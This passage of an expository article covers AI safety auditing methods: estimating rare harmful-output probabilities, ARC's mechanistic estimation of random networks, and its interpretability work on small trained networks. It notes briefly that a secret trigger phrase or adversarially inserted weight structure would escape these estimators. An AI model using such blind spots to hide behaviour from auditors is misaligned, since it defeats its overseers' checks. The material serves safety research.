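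The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Starting from 1,000 queries, Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output across as many as 500,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. That chance could be high even when each query was unlikely to produce a bad output.

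The chance of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of the chance of harmful output, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. As a check, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that signalled harmful content. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but because they had to sample repeatedly, they could test no more than 10,000 queries, and the behaviour had to be common enough to appear in a few hundred answers.

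*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates the chance of a harmful output instead of the chance of a fixed sentence, using the deliberately unsafe version of the model mentioned earlier. To make that version, Angell and his co-authors took the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless examples and added it to the model's activations as it ran. They then blended the result with the original model to keep the two close, and used the blend for importance sampling. They worked with 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, the smallest with about a billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

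Estimates from 1,000 samples of the unsafe version generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. However, the comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer, and those are the cases where an auditor would most need the method. The estimates also depend heavily on wording. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the estimate rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Because a low estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the next, Angell and colleagues forecast risk across a population of prompts instead. They split 7,725 paraphrases into an evaluation set and a larger deployment set, and estimates from the first reliably forecast the worst cases in the second.

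Both studies assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it. They tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Their expectation would hold if the worst queries in a billion were more extreme versions of the worst queries in a thousand. A secret phrase that unlocks the model would not fit this pattern, and the ten highest scores in an evaluation without the phrase would contain no sign of it.

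### Why none of these numbers is an upper bound

A developer deciding whether to release a model would like to state an upper limit on how often it fails. None of the methods supports such a claim, each for a different reason.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average over many repetitions. But if the triggering inputs are hard to find, most repetitions return zero and a few return a very large number, so an auditor who runs the method once will almost certainly get zero. Any sampling distribution $Q$ that makes some inputs more common than they are under $D$ must also make others rarer. If the failures are among the rarer inputs, sampling from $Q$ is less likely to find one than sampling from $D$. Without further knowledge of where the failures lie, 65,536 samples from $Q$ with no failures therefore can't justify a tighter upper bound on the failure probability than 65,536 samples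 from $D$ with no failures.

The usual margin of error doesn't show that a sampler has missed a whole class of triggering inputs. The margin depends on the spread of the sampled values, which doesn't reflect the missed inputs, so the result is a narrow margin around an estimate that is too low. A successful search can prove only that the failure rate is at least the combined probability under $D$ of the distinct failing inputs it found.

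The accuracy of an extrapolated estimate depends on an assumption about the tail. Quadratic Logit Decomposition assumes that two parts of an activation are independent, multilevel splitting assumes a Student-t curve, and Jones and colleagues assume a straight line. Samples can support these assumptions only in the range they cover. Parulekar and Liu write that their estimates are "not certified bounds on harmful behavior under arbitrary deployment prompts" and should be combined with other checks. A developer who needs an upper bound on the failure rate still has to use the $3/n$ rule or a proof.

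## Deducing a random network's average and rare outputs from its weights

All the estimators in those comparisons begin by running the model. ARC's larger aim is to skip the runs and work out the distribution of the activations from the weights alone. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for a simple kind of network with random weights. (This is Wilson Wu, and the Wu of Wu and Hilton is Gabriel Wu.)

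### The matching sampling principle

The work tests a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta$ be the function, with parameters $\theta$, that combines a network with its catastrophe detector and returns a number for each input. Sampling its output on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an estimate of the average with an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the output's variance. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 10,000 runs. The conjecture is that an estimator can reach the same accuracy in the same time by deduction if it also receives an explanation $\pi$ of the network's structure, which can't be much longer than the list of parameters.

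ARC's first version of the statement had a loophole, because $\pi$ could simply contain the answer. To close it, ARC gives the network a second input $c$, the context, and asks for the average output over $x$ in a randomly chosen context. A short explanation has no room for a separate answer to every context. The principle then says that for every architecture there is an estimator $\mathbb{G}$, and for every $\theta$ a short explanation $\pi$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

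- $\mathbb{G}(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O(\text{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$, which is the time sampling takes, up to a constant factor.
- Its error is no worse than that of sampling, on average over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(\mathbb{G}(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

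- It is mechanistic.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". It uses the word loosely to mean deducing an answer from the network's structure. Its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, though it admits this isn't entirely correct.

An estimator can run the network and still be mechanistic. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits, a simple argument gives an estimated average output of 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that a gap too large to be chance must have a structural cause. Perhaps several gates share inputs, which the explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation is then only that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator can cover every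 case by running the circuit once for each combination.

For some activation functions, Wu and colleagues evaluate a one-dimensional integral by adding up the integrand's values at 100 fixed points. They concede in a footnote that this is arguably not mechanistic and leave the question for later.

The 10-bit circuit also shows why ARC asks only that a mechanistic estimator match random sampling. With time for just 512 runs, the estimator can check half the input combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its squared error is only somewhat lower than that of 512 random samples, because the remaining uncertainty has no structure to exploit.

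ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks. The accuracy of sampling depends only on the number of runs and the variance of the output, so a simple internal structure doesn't improve it. A mechanistic estimator does benefit from such structure, as in the earlier example of the three unrelated conditions. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on highly structured ones. This doesn't follow from the principle, which guarantees only a match and gives no method for finding the explanation. ARC's proposal to build the explanation during training has its own version of the principle.

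Wu and colleagues point out that the conjecture would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of each program's strategy. Their intuition is that checking cases at random should never beat choosing deliberately which ones to check. ARC has found mechanistic algorithms that compete with sampling on a few mathematical problems, such as estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true.

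### Adding two ReLUs by hand

Wu and colleagues study the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, in which each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. They mainly use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A network of width $n$ has $n$ inputs, $n$ neurons in each hidden layer and $n$ outputs. Each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a common starting point for training. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers.

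The task is to use the weights of one particular network to estimate each output's average over all inputs. Most theory of random networks averages over the weights instead. Here that average is zero by symmetry, because each weight in the last matrix is as likely to be positive as negative, so it gives no information about any particular network.

The algorithm describes the activations by their cumulants. The first cumulant of a random quantity is its mean and the second is its variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and dividing it by the cube of the standard deviation gives the skew. For a normal distribution, the third and all higher cumulants are zero, so they measure departures from normality. Cumulants are convenient because they add when independent quantities are summed.

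The smallest interesting case takes a few lines. Two independent standard normal inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ each pass through a ReLU, and a final neuron adds the results:

$$S = \max(X_1, 0) + \max(X_2, 0).$$

To estimate how often $S$ exceeds 3, we first compute its cumulants. One ReLU output has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.399$. Its average square is 0.5, so its variance is $0.5 - 0.159 = 0.341$. Its average cube is $\sqrt{2/\pi} = 0.798$, so its third cumulant is $0.798 - 3(0.399)(0.5) + 2(0.399)^3 = 0.326$. Doubling the mean, variance and third cumulant gives those of $S$, which are 0.798, 0.682 and 0.653.

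Suppose first that $S$ is normal with this mean and variance. The standard deviation is 0.826, so the threshold is $z = (3 - 0.798)/0.826 = 2.67$ standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable exceeds this threshold with probability 0.0038.

The skew is $\gamma = 0.653/0.826^3 = 1.16$, and the long tail is on the right. The standard correction for skew adds a term to the normal estimate:

$$\mathbb{P}(S > 3) \approx Q(z) + \frac{\gamma}{6}\,(z^2 - 1)\,\varphi(z) = 0.0038 + 0.0135 = 0.0173.$$

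Here $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, and $\varphi(z) = 0.0114$ is the height of the bell curve at $z$.

The exact probability can also be calculated. The sum exceeds 3 either when one input is above 3 and the other is negative, or when both are positive and add up to more than 3. The first case has probability $2 \times 0.00135 \times 0.5 = 0.00135$. For the second, the plain sum $X_1 + X_2$ exceeds 3 with probability $q = 0.01695$, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees shows that the probability of this happening with one input negative is exactly $q^2 = 0.00029$. The total is therefore $0.00135 + 0.01695 - 0.00029 = 0.0180$. The normal estimate is nearly five times too low, while the corrected one is within 4%.

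The correction fails further out. For a threshold of 5 the same steps give:

| Threshold | Mean and variance only | With skew | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.0173 | 0.0180 |
| 5 | $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

At a threshold of 5, the corrected estimate is about 43 times too low. Adding higher cumulants doesn't necessarily help. At a threshold of 3, the fourth-cumulant term raises the estimate to 0.024, and the squared-skew term, which belongs to the same order of the expansion, lowers it to 0.020. Both are worse than the estimate with skew alone.

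### Carrying cumulants from layer to layer

In a real network, the second-layer neurons all take the same first-layer outputs as input, so they are no longer independent. The algorithm therefore has to track joint cumulants, which describe how several neurons vary together; for two neurons, the joint cumulant is their covariance. A joint cumulant is zero whenever the neurons divide into groups that are independent of each other. Ignoring joint cumulants above some order therefore applies the presumption of independence to any dependence that the lower orders don't capture. Christiano and colleagues introduced this method, called cumulant propagation, for circuits of additions and multiplications.

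Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order $K$ and start from the inputs, whose means are 0 and whose covariance matrix is the identity. They then update the cumulants at each step of the network until they reach the output. The first cumulant of the output is their estimate.

If a layer's activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then after multiplication by a weight matrix $W$ they have mean $W\mu$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one copy of $W$ for each index, and all of these formulas are exact.

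The activation function is harder because it is not linear. Wu and colleagues replace it with a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials that gives the best approximation of each degree when the input is normal. For a ReLU with a standard normal input $z$ the series begins

$$\max(z, 0) \approx 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1) + \dots$$

The cumulants after the activation function are then sums of products of these coefficients and the cumulants before it. For two standard normal neurons with correlation $\rho$, the covariance of their ReLU outputs is

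$$\frac{\rho}{4} + 0.080\,\rho^2 + \dots$$

In a random network of width 256, two different neurons in the first layer typically have a correlation of about 1/16. The first term of the series for their covariance is 0.0156 and the second is only 0.0003, so stopping after one term gives an error of 2%. The error is larger for a neuron's variance because its correlation with itself is 1. The first term gives 0.25, while the exact figure, from the example above, is 0.341. Widening the network reduces the error for pairs of different neurons but not the error in the variance.

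The remedy is to treat repeated neurons separately. Wu and colleagues expand powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. For $K = 2$, this means calculating each neuron's variance exactly and approximating only the covariances between different neurons. When $K$ is odd, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order, such as the total variance when $K = 1$. In tests without these two adjustments, the algorithm's error stopped falling as the network got wider.

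### What the theorems guarantee

With both adjustments, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. A larger $K$ also takes more computation, because a table of $K$-th-order cumulants has $n^K$ entries and multiplying it by the weights takes on the order of $n^{K+1}$ operations. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, the algorithm uses the smallest $K$ for which $1/n^K$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$.

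Wu and colleagues prove that this basic version achieves a squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$. Sampling takes the same time, since it needs $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of about $n^2$ operations each. Their second theorem shows that a factorized version, which stores the largest cumulant table as a product of smaller ones, takes time $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, a factor of $n$ less than sampling, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is $O(1/n^2)$. At lower accuracy, the algorithm doesn't need the large tables, so there is nothing to factorize.

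Both theorems hold for a fixed number of layers as the width grows, and the $O$ hides constants that depend on the depth. They also assume that the activation function is a polynomial, which the ReLU is not, though Wu and colleagues believe the proofs would extend to other functions with more work. The error is averaged over random draws of the weights, whereas the matching sampling principle requires an accurate estimate for every setting of the weights, with the help of an explanation. Random networks don't need an explanation, so this estimator receives only $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$.

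### Where the method beats sampling and where it loses

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and orders $K$ from 1 to 4. To find the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on $2^{34}$ inputs, about 17 billion. They compared the algorithm with sampling at equal numbers of floating-point operations (FLOPs). Tracking means and covariances in a network of width 256 with four hidden layers takes about as many FLOPs as running the network 700 times.

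At width 256, the factorized versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces random inputs with evenly spread ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

The algorithm does worse relative to sampling as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements at width 256 roughly follow this curve. On this curve, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 16 at $K = 4$, while the error of sampling does not increase with depth. The algorithm also does poorly on narrow networks, where raising $K$ can make it worse, as adding the fourth cumulant did for the sum of two ReLUs.

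The algorithm also generally performed worse relative to sampling in wall-clock time than in FLOPs, though it still beat sampling for networks with two hidden layers. The code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which run slowly in ordinary Python, and the FLOP counts leave out redundant work that a better implementation would avoid.

### Rare events and training

To estimate a tail probability, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. They tested the factorized algorithm with $K = 3$ on 205 random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and grouped the results by the size of the true probability.

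The algorithm used about as many FLOPs as $N = 5{,}695$ runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than always guessing zero when the probability is below $1/N$, or about 1.8 in 10,000. At a probability 100 times lower, about 1.8 in a million, 99% of sets of $N$ runs contain no event. The other 1% give an estimate around 100 times too high, so the root-mean-square relative error is about 1,000%. The algorithm's relative error at this probability was under 30%. It continued to beat the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below $1/N$, roughly 2 in 100 million. At small enough probabilities, neither it nor any alternative did much better than guessing zero.

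Two of the alternatives combined sampling with extrapolation. One measured the mean and variance of the final neurons from samples and assumed a normal curve, much like the Gaussian method that Wu and Hilton tested. The other also measured the third cumulant and did better, so the skew matters, as it did for the two ReLUs. Calculating the third cumulant from the weights did better still, because this gives a more accurate value than a few thousand samples do. The skew is much smaller in a wide random network than in the two-ReLU example, because each neuron adds up hundreds of terms with positive and negative weights. The correction therefore holds much further into the tail, but it still fails eventually.

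The estimates are smooth functions of the weights, so they can also guide training. Wu and colleagues used them for distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher network. The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. The student learned without being run on any inputs. At each of 256 steps, the algorithm used the two networks' weights to estimate the average squared difference between their outputs, and gradient descent reduced the estimate.

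Ordinary training with batches of 36 random inputs was slightly more efficient than training on the deduced estimate, with similar compute per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that their method may do worse because its guarantees apply only to random networks, and the student is no longer random after a few steps. They also note that errors from random batches tend to cancel out over many steps, while the error in the deduced estimate is the same each time.

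The eventual aim, as with Wu and Hilton's work on extrapolation, is to train against dangerous events too rare to appear in any batch.

### The estimation challenge of 2026

ARC is now looking for better algorithms through the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest it runs with AIcrowd. Contestants submit code that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activation of each neuron, within a FLOP budget. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error on the final layer multiplied by the share of the budget used. ARC sets a minimum share so that guesses that use very little compute can't win. It allows any method, including sampling, but said at the launch in May 2026 that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

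The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with 8 layers. In June, Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and brought the prize pool to more than $150,000 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods then tended to be variations of sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). For the second phase, the organisers switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If the error does grow as $(L/n)^K$, this change makes it 512 times smaller for $K = 3$.

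Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks when Phase 2 opened, and the prizes depend on those private tests. The evidence so far comes from the public leaderboard and contestants' own accounts.

In Phase 1, many strong entries ran the network on a fixed set of input directions, spread as evenly as possible. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that this approach scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Team Puffi entered both a sampling method and a mechanistic one. The mechanistic entry, described in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi*, builds on the algorithm of Wu and colleagues but approximates the higher cumulants differently. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the write-ups, this change cut the error at layer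 32 by 77% compared with the factorized algorithm at $K = 3$, but the result was still about eight times worse than evenly spread sampling on the same networks.

The second phase looks very different. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes a third-order version of cumulant propagation that ranked about tenth in September. The published factorized algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget at this size, so most of the work went into making it more efficient. The table compares public scores from the two phases.

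| Method | Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Phase 1: width 256, 32 layers | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Evenly spread sampling with a correction (Team Puffi) | Phase 1 | $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Cumulant method (Team Puffi) | Phase 1 | $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Plain sampling | Phase 2: width 1,024, 16 layers | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Means and covariances only (ARC's example code) | Phase 2 | $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
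| Third-order cumulants (504aldo) | Phase 2 | $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The cumulant method was about two and a half times worse than plain sampling on the deep, narrow networks and about 200 times better on the wide, shallower ones. The leaderboard results support ARC's expectation for the wide networks but, so far, contradict it for the deep ones.

Some of the improvement comes from fitting. The fourth-order cumulants took too much computation to track, so 504aldo replaced most of them with a multiple of the covariance, with a different multiplier for each layer. This roughly halved the error. But 504aldo fitted the multipliers to eight public networks and has no confirmed explanation of why the rule works. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. A fitted constant can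 improve a score without improving anyone's understanding of the network, and it may not work for networks unlike those used in the fit.

### Random weights, known inputs and few layers

The evidence for deducing outputs from weights comes almost entirely from untrained networks. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or in a narrow network when the required error becomes very small. Sampling becomes more accurate with more runs, whereas adding cumulants can make an estimate worse.

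The input distribution is also unusually simple. The algorithm starts from the exact cumulants of the inputs, which are easy to write down for independent normal numbers. Wu and Hilton's artificial token distributions also have exact formulas, but the prompts that people send to a language model don't. Wu and colleagues list handling input distributions known only from a collection of examples as one of the main open problems.

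The method is hardest to extend to trained networks, because it relies on high-order connections being weak. Suppose two fair coins are each scored as +1 or −1, and a third variable is their product. Any two of the three variables are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that tracks only means and covariances treats all three as independent and gives a 50% chance that the product of all three is −1, but that product is always +1. The same construction works at any order, since $K$ coins and their product have no connection that involves $K$ or fewer of them. Random weights almost never produce a strong connection of this kind in a wide network, but training could produce one if it lowered the loss, and an adversary could insert one on purpose.

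Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder to which cumulant propagation might still apply. They expect that finding the structured part would require a record of training or, if an adversary chose the weights, of how the adversary chose them.

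## Explaining a trained network of 432 parameters

Training gives a network's weights structure that random weights lack, and an estimator for trained networks must account for that structure. To find out how hard this is, ARC has been studying trained networks small enough to analyze by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one up in size that it has studied in depth has 432, and ARC hasn't managed to explain it.

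ARC thinks researchers have put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex models, relative to partly understanding enormous ones. Researchers have fully explained some small networks, such as those that do modular addition (clock arithmetic), but ARC doesn't think the field is close to explaining most of AlgZoo. It expects nobody to fully understand a model with billions of parameters until networks with a few hundred are easy to explain.

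### The second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Given 3, 5 and 4, the right answer is the third position. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and keep a running summary in a short vector $h$, the hidden state. It starts at zero, and each new number $x_t$ updates it:

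$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t).$$

After the network reads the last number, a third matrix $W^{oh}$ converts the hidden state into one logit per position, and the position with the highest logit is the answer. The parameters are the entries of the three matrices. ARC draws the input numbers independently from a standard normal distribution and tries to explain why the trained network is so often right.

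ARC uses "explanation" to mean a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. For a sequence of ten numbers, someone who hadn't looked at the weights would estimate an accuracy of 10%, because there are ten possible answers. This counts as a mechanistic estimate, but a very crude one. ARC tried to find better estimates for three networks.

| Numbers in the sequence | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version | Best estimate from the weights |
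|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Far cheaper than sampling |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons | None that competes with sampling |

### Deducing an error rate from ten weights

With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one, so the network has to compare $x_0$ with $x_1$. ARC first rescales the two hidden neurons, which doesn't change the output, so that the first neuron receives each input with weight +1 and the second with weight −1. The recurrent weights then have the form

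$$W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -a & b \\ c & -d \end{pmatrix},$$

with $a$ and $d$ between 0 and 1, and $b$ and $c$ at least 1.

In ARC's hand-built version, all four are exactly 1. On the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second number, the first neuron holds $5 - 3 = 2$, and the second neuron holds 0 because $3 - 5$ is negative. The output weights turn this into logits of 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. In general, one neuron ends up with the amount by which $x_1$ exceeds $x_0$ and the other with the amount by which $x_0$ exceeds $x_1$, so the network is right on every input.

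The trained weights have the same signs but are not all equal to 1. Let $\Delta$ be the second position's logit minus the first's. It should be positive when $x_0$ is larger and negative when $x_1$ is larger. The output weights make $\Delta$ equal to $Q$ times the second neuron minus $P$ times the first, where $P$ and $Q$ are positive. When $x_0$ is positive, the neurons end up holding $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - a x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(c x_0 - x_1)$, which gives three cases:

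- If $x_1$ is above $c x_0$, only the first neuron is active, and $\Delta = -P(x_1 - a x_0)$. This is negative, as it should be.
- If $x_1$ is below $a x_0$, only the second neuron is active, and $\Delta = Q(c x_0 - x_1)$. This is positive, as it should be.
- If $x_1$ is between the two, both neurons are active, and $\Delta = (Pa + Qc)\,x_0 - (P + Q)\,x_1$.

The line $x_0 = x_1$ runs through the last region. The network can be right on both sides of the line only if the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ are equal, which requires a weighted average of $a$ and $c$ to be exactly 1. In the trained network, the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. Negative values of $x_0$ give three more regions, with $b$ and $d$ in place of $a$ and $c$, and the coefficients in the middle region are again almost equal.

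The network therefore fails only when $x_1/x_0$ is between 1 and a value that differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. On a graph of $x_1$ against $x_0$, these inputs form two thin wedges along the diagonal. Near the diagonal, a change in slope of 1/2,048 turns a line by half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian. All directions are equally likely for normal inputs, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that the wedges take up:

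$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

The measured error rate is very close to this. The deduction takes a few arithmetic operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

### Counting surprise

An accurate estimate isn't necessarily a complete explanation, because someone can get one by checking every case. ARC's test for completeness is surprise accounting, which asks how much of a coincidence the network's behaviour still is for someone who has the explanation. It measures coincidence in bits. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The total has two parts:

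$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first part counts the facts in the explanation that hold for no apparent reason. The second is the improbability that remains given those facts.

ARC illustrates the method with a logic circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

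| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is true 3/4 of the time on random inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in the top half is an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa | 23 | 0 | 23 |

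Given the last observation, the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always true. Using the pattern of NOT gates brought almost no gain by itself, since it took 15 bits and saved about 15, but the final explanation depends on it.

ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, both measured in bits. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, applies about 10 bits of optimisation. If the total surprise is larger than the optimisation that training applied, the behaviour is still a bigger coincidence than training can account for, and the explanation is missing something. If it is no larger, ARC counts the explanation as a full understanding. Even a lookup table can meet this standard when a network has memorised its facts and no shorter account exists.

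For the 10-parameter network, the surprise given the explanation is close to zero because the calculation is almost exact. The explanation itself takes 40 bits. Checking the signs of ten weights and whether each of four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size takes 14 bits, and checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions takes 4 more. In each of the two middle regions, two coefficients agree to within 1 part in $2^{11}$, an 11-bit coincidence, which adds 22 bits. In the algebra above, the four outer comparisons follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so 36 might be a fairer count, but the difference doesn't affect ARC's conclusion.

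ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions nearly equal, but it did not measure this amount. The only firm limit ARC gives is that the optimisation can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC explained the smallest network nearly by brute force, checking the regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so on a much longer sequence the checks would require far more bits than the weights contain and more compute than sampling. The 32-parameter network is already too deep for ARC to accept this kind of explanation.

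ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the 32-parameter network, which let one calculation replace several. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, using different symmetries and different amounts of compute. Both are about as efficient as sampling, though ARC is less sure that they amount to a full understanding.

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features, meaning quantities that individual neurons store. Two of the sixteen neurons together store the largest number so far, which is always their sum. After each step, neuron 2 holds the largest of the earlier numbers, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. On the sequence 3, 5, 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0).

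Neurons 6 and 7 receive input from this pair. Neuron 7 holds how far the newest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same for a maximum that leaves out the second-newest number, and neuron 1 for one that leaves out the third-newest. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number, provided it's positive. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and gets 99% of sequences right.

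The analysis covered only five of the 16 neurons. Most of the other eleven have dense connections to the rest of the network, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in its hand-built network. The weights also fit the descriptions above only approximately. ARC didn't track the resulting errors, which matter more for the more complicated neurons.

### Why features are not yet a safety claim

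All of the 10-parameter network's failures come from a mismatch of 1 part in 2,048. Someone who summarised the network as subtracting one number from the other and checking the sign would imply that it never fails. As with the engineering assistant's thousand weak mechanisms, the failure rate depends on what the summary leaves out.

The neglected part is much larger in the 432-parameter network. The leave-one-out features are enough for 99% accuracy in the hand-built network, but the trained network fails on 4.7% of sequences. Knowing what five neurons do isn't enough to predict which sequences it fails on, or how many it would fail on if the inputs changed.

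Sampling is an easy way to estimate the network's accuracy. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. Each run takes roughly 3,000 multiplications, so a laptop can do them all in a fraction of a second. Nobody has shown how to do as well by deduction from the 432 weights, and ARC would consider doing so a major research breakthrough.

### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC has issued a public challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network mechanistically, with a squared error no larger than sampling achieves for the same compute. Because an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. It has also released five more networks of the same shape, and a good method should work on those too.

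Nobody appears to have met the challenge. In August 2026, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper on the presumption of independence, announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he had come back as ARC's executive director. Replying to a comment, he wrote that "explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for us".

The same commenter then claimed to have solved the 432-parameter network. According to a summary that the commenter had an AI model write, a tool called ATLAS computes the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, which exactly matches the sampled figure. This counts against the claim, because a sampled accuracy contains random error and an independent calculation should differ from it slightly. The match suggests that both figures came from the same samples. The commenter has kept the code private and has not reported the comparison ARC asks for, between the tool's error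 and the error of sampling at equal compute.

ARC's contest with AIcrowd uses random networks, so it won't settle the question for trained ones. AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

### Will explanations scale?

David Matolcsi worked on the AlgZoo networks. He is the former ARC researcher who doubted that a model's weights could reveal how often unkind prompts are also untrue. He left ARC in January 2025 because he had become very sceptical of its programme. His main objection concerns what he and his colleagues called empirical regularities, facts a model learned from its data that have no deeper explanation inside the model.

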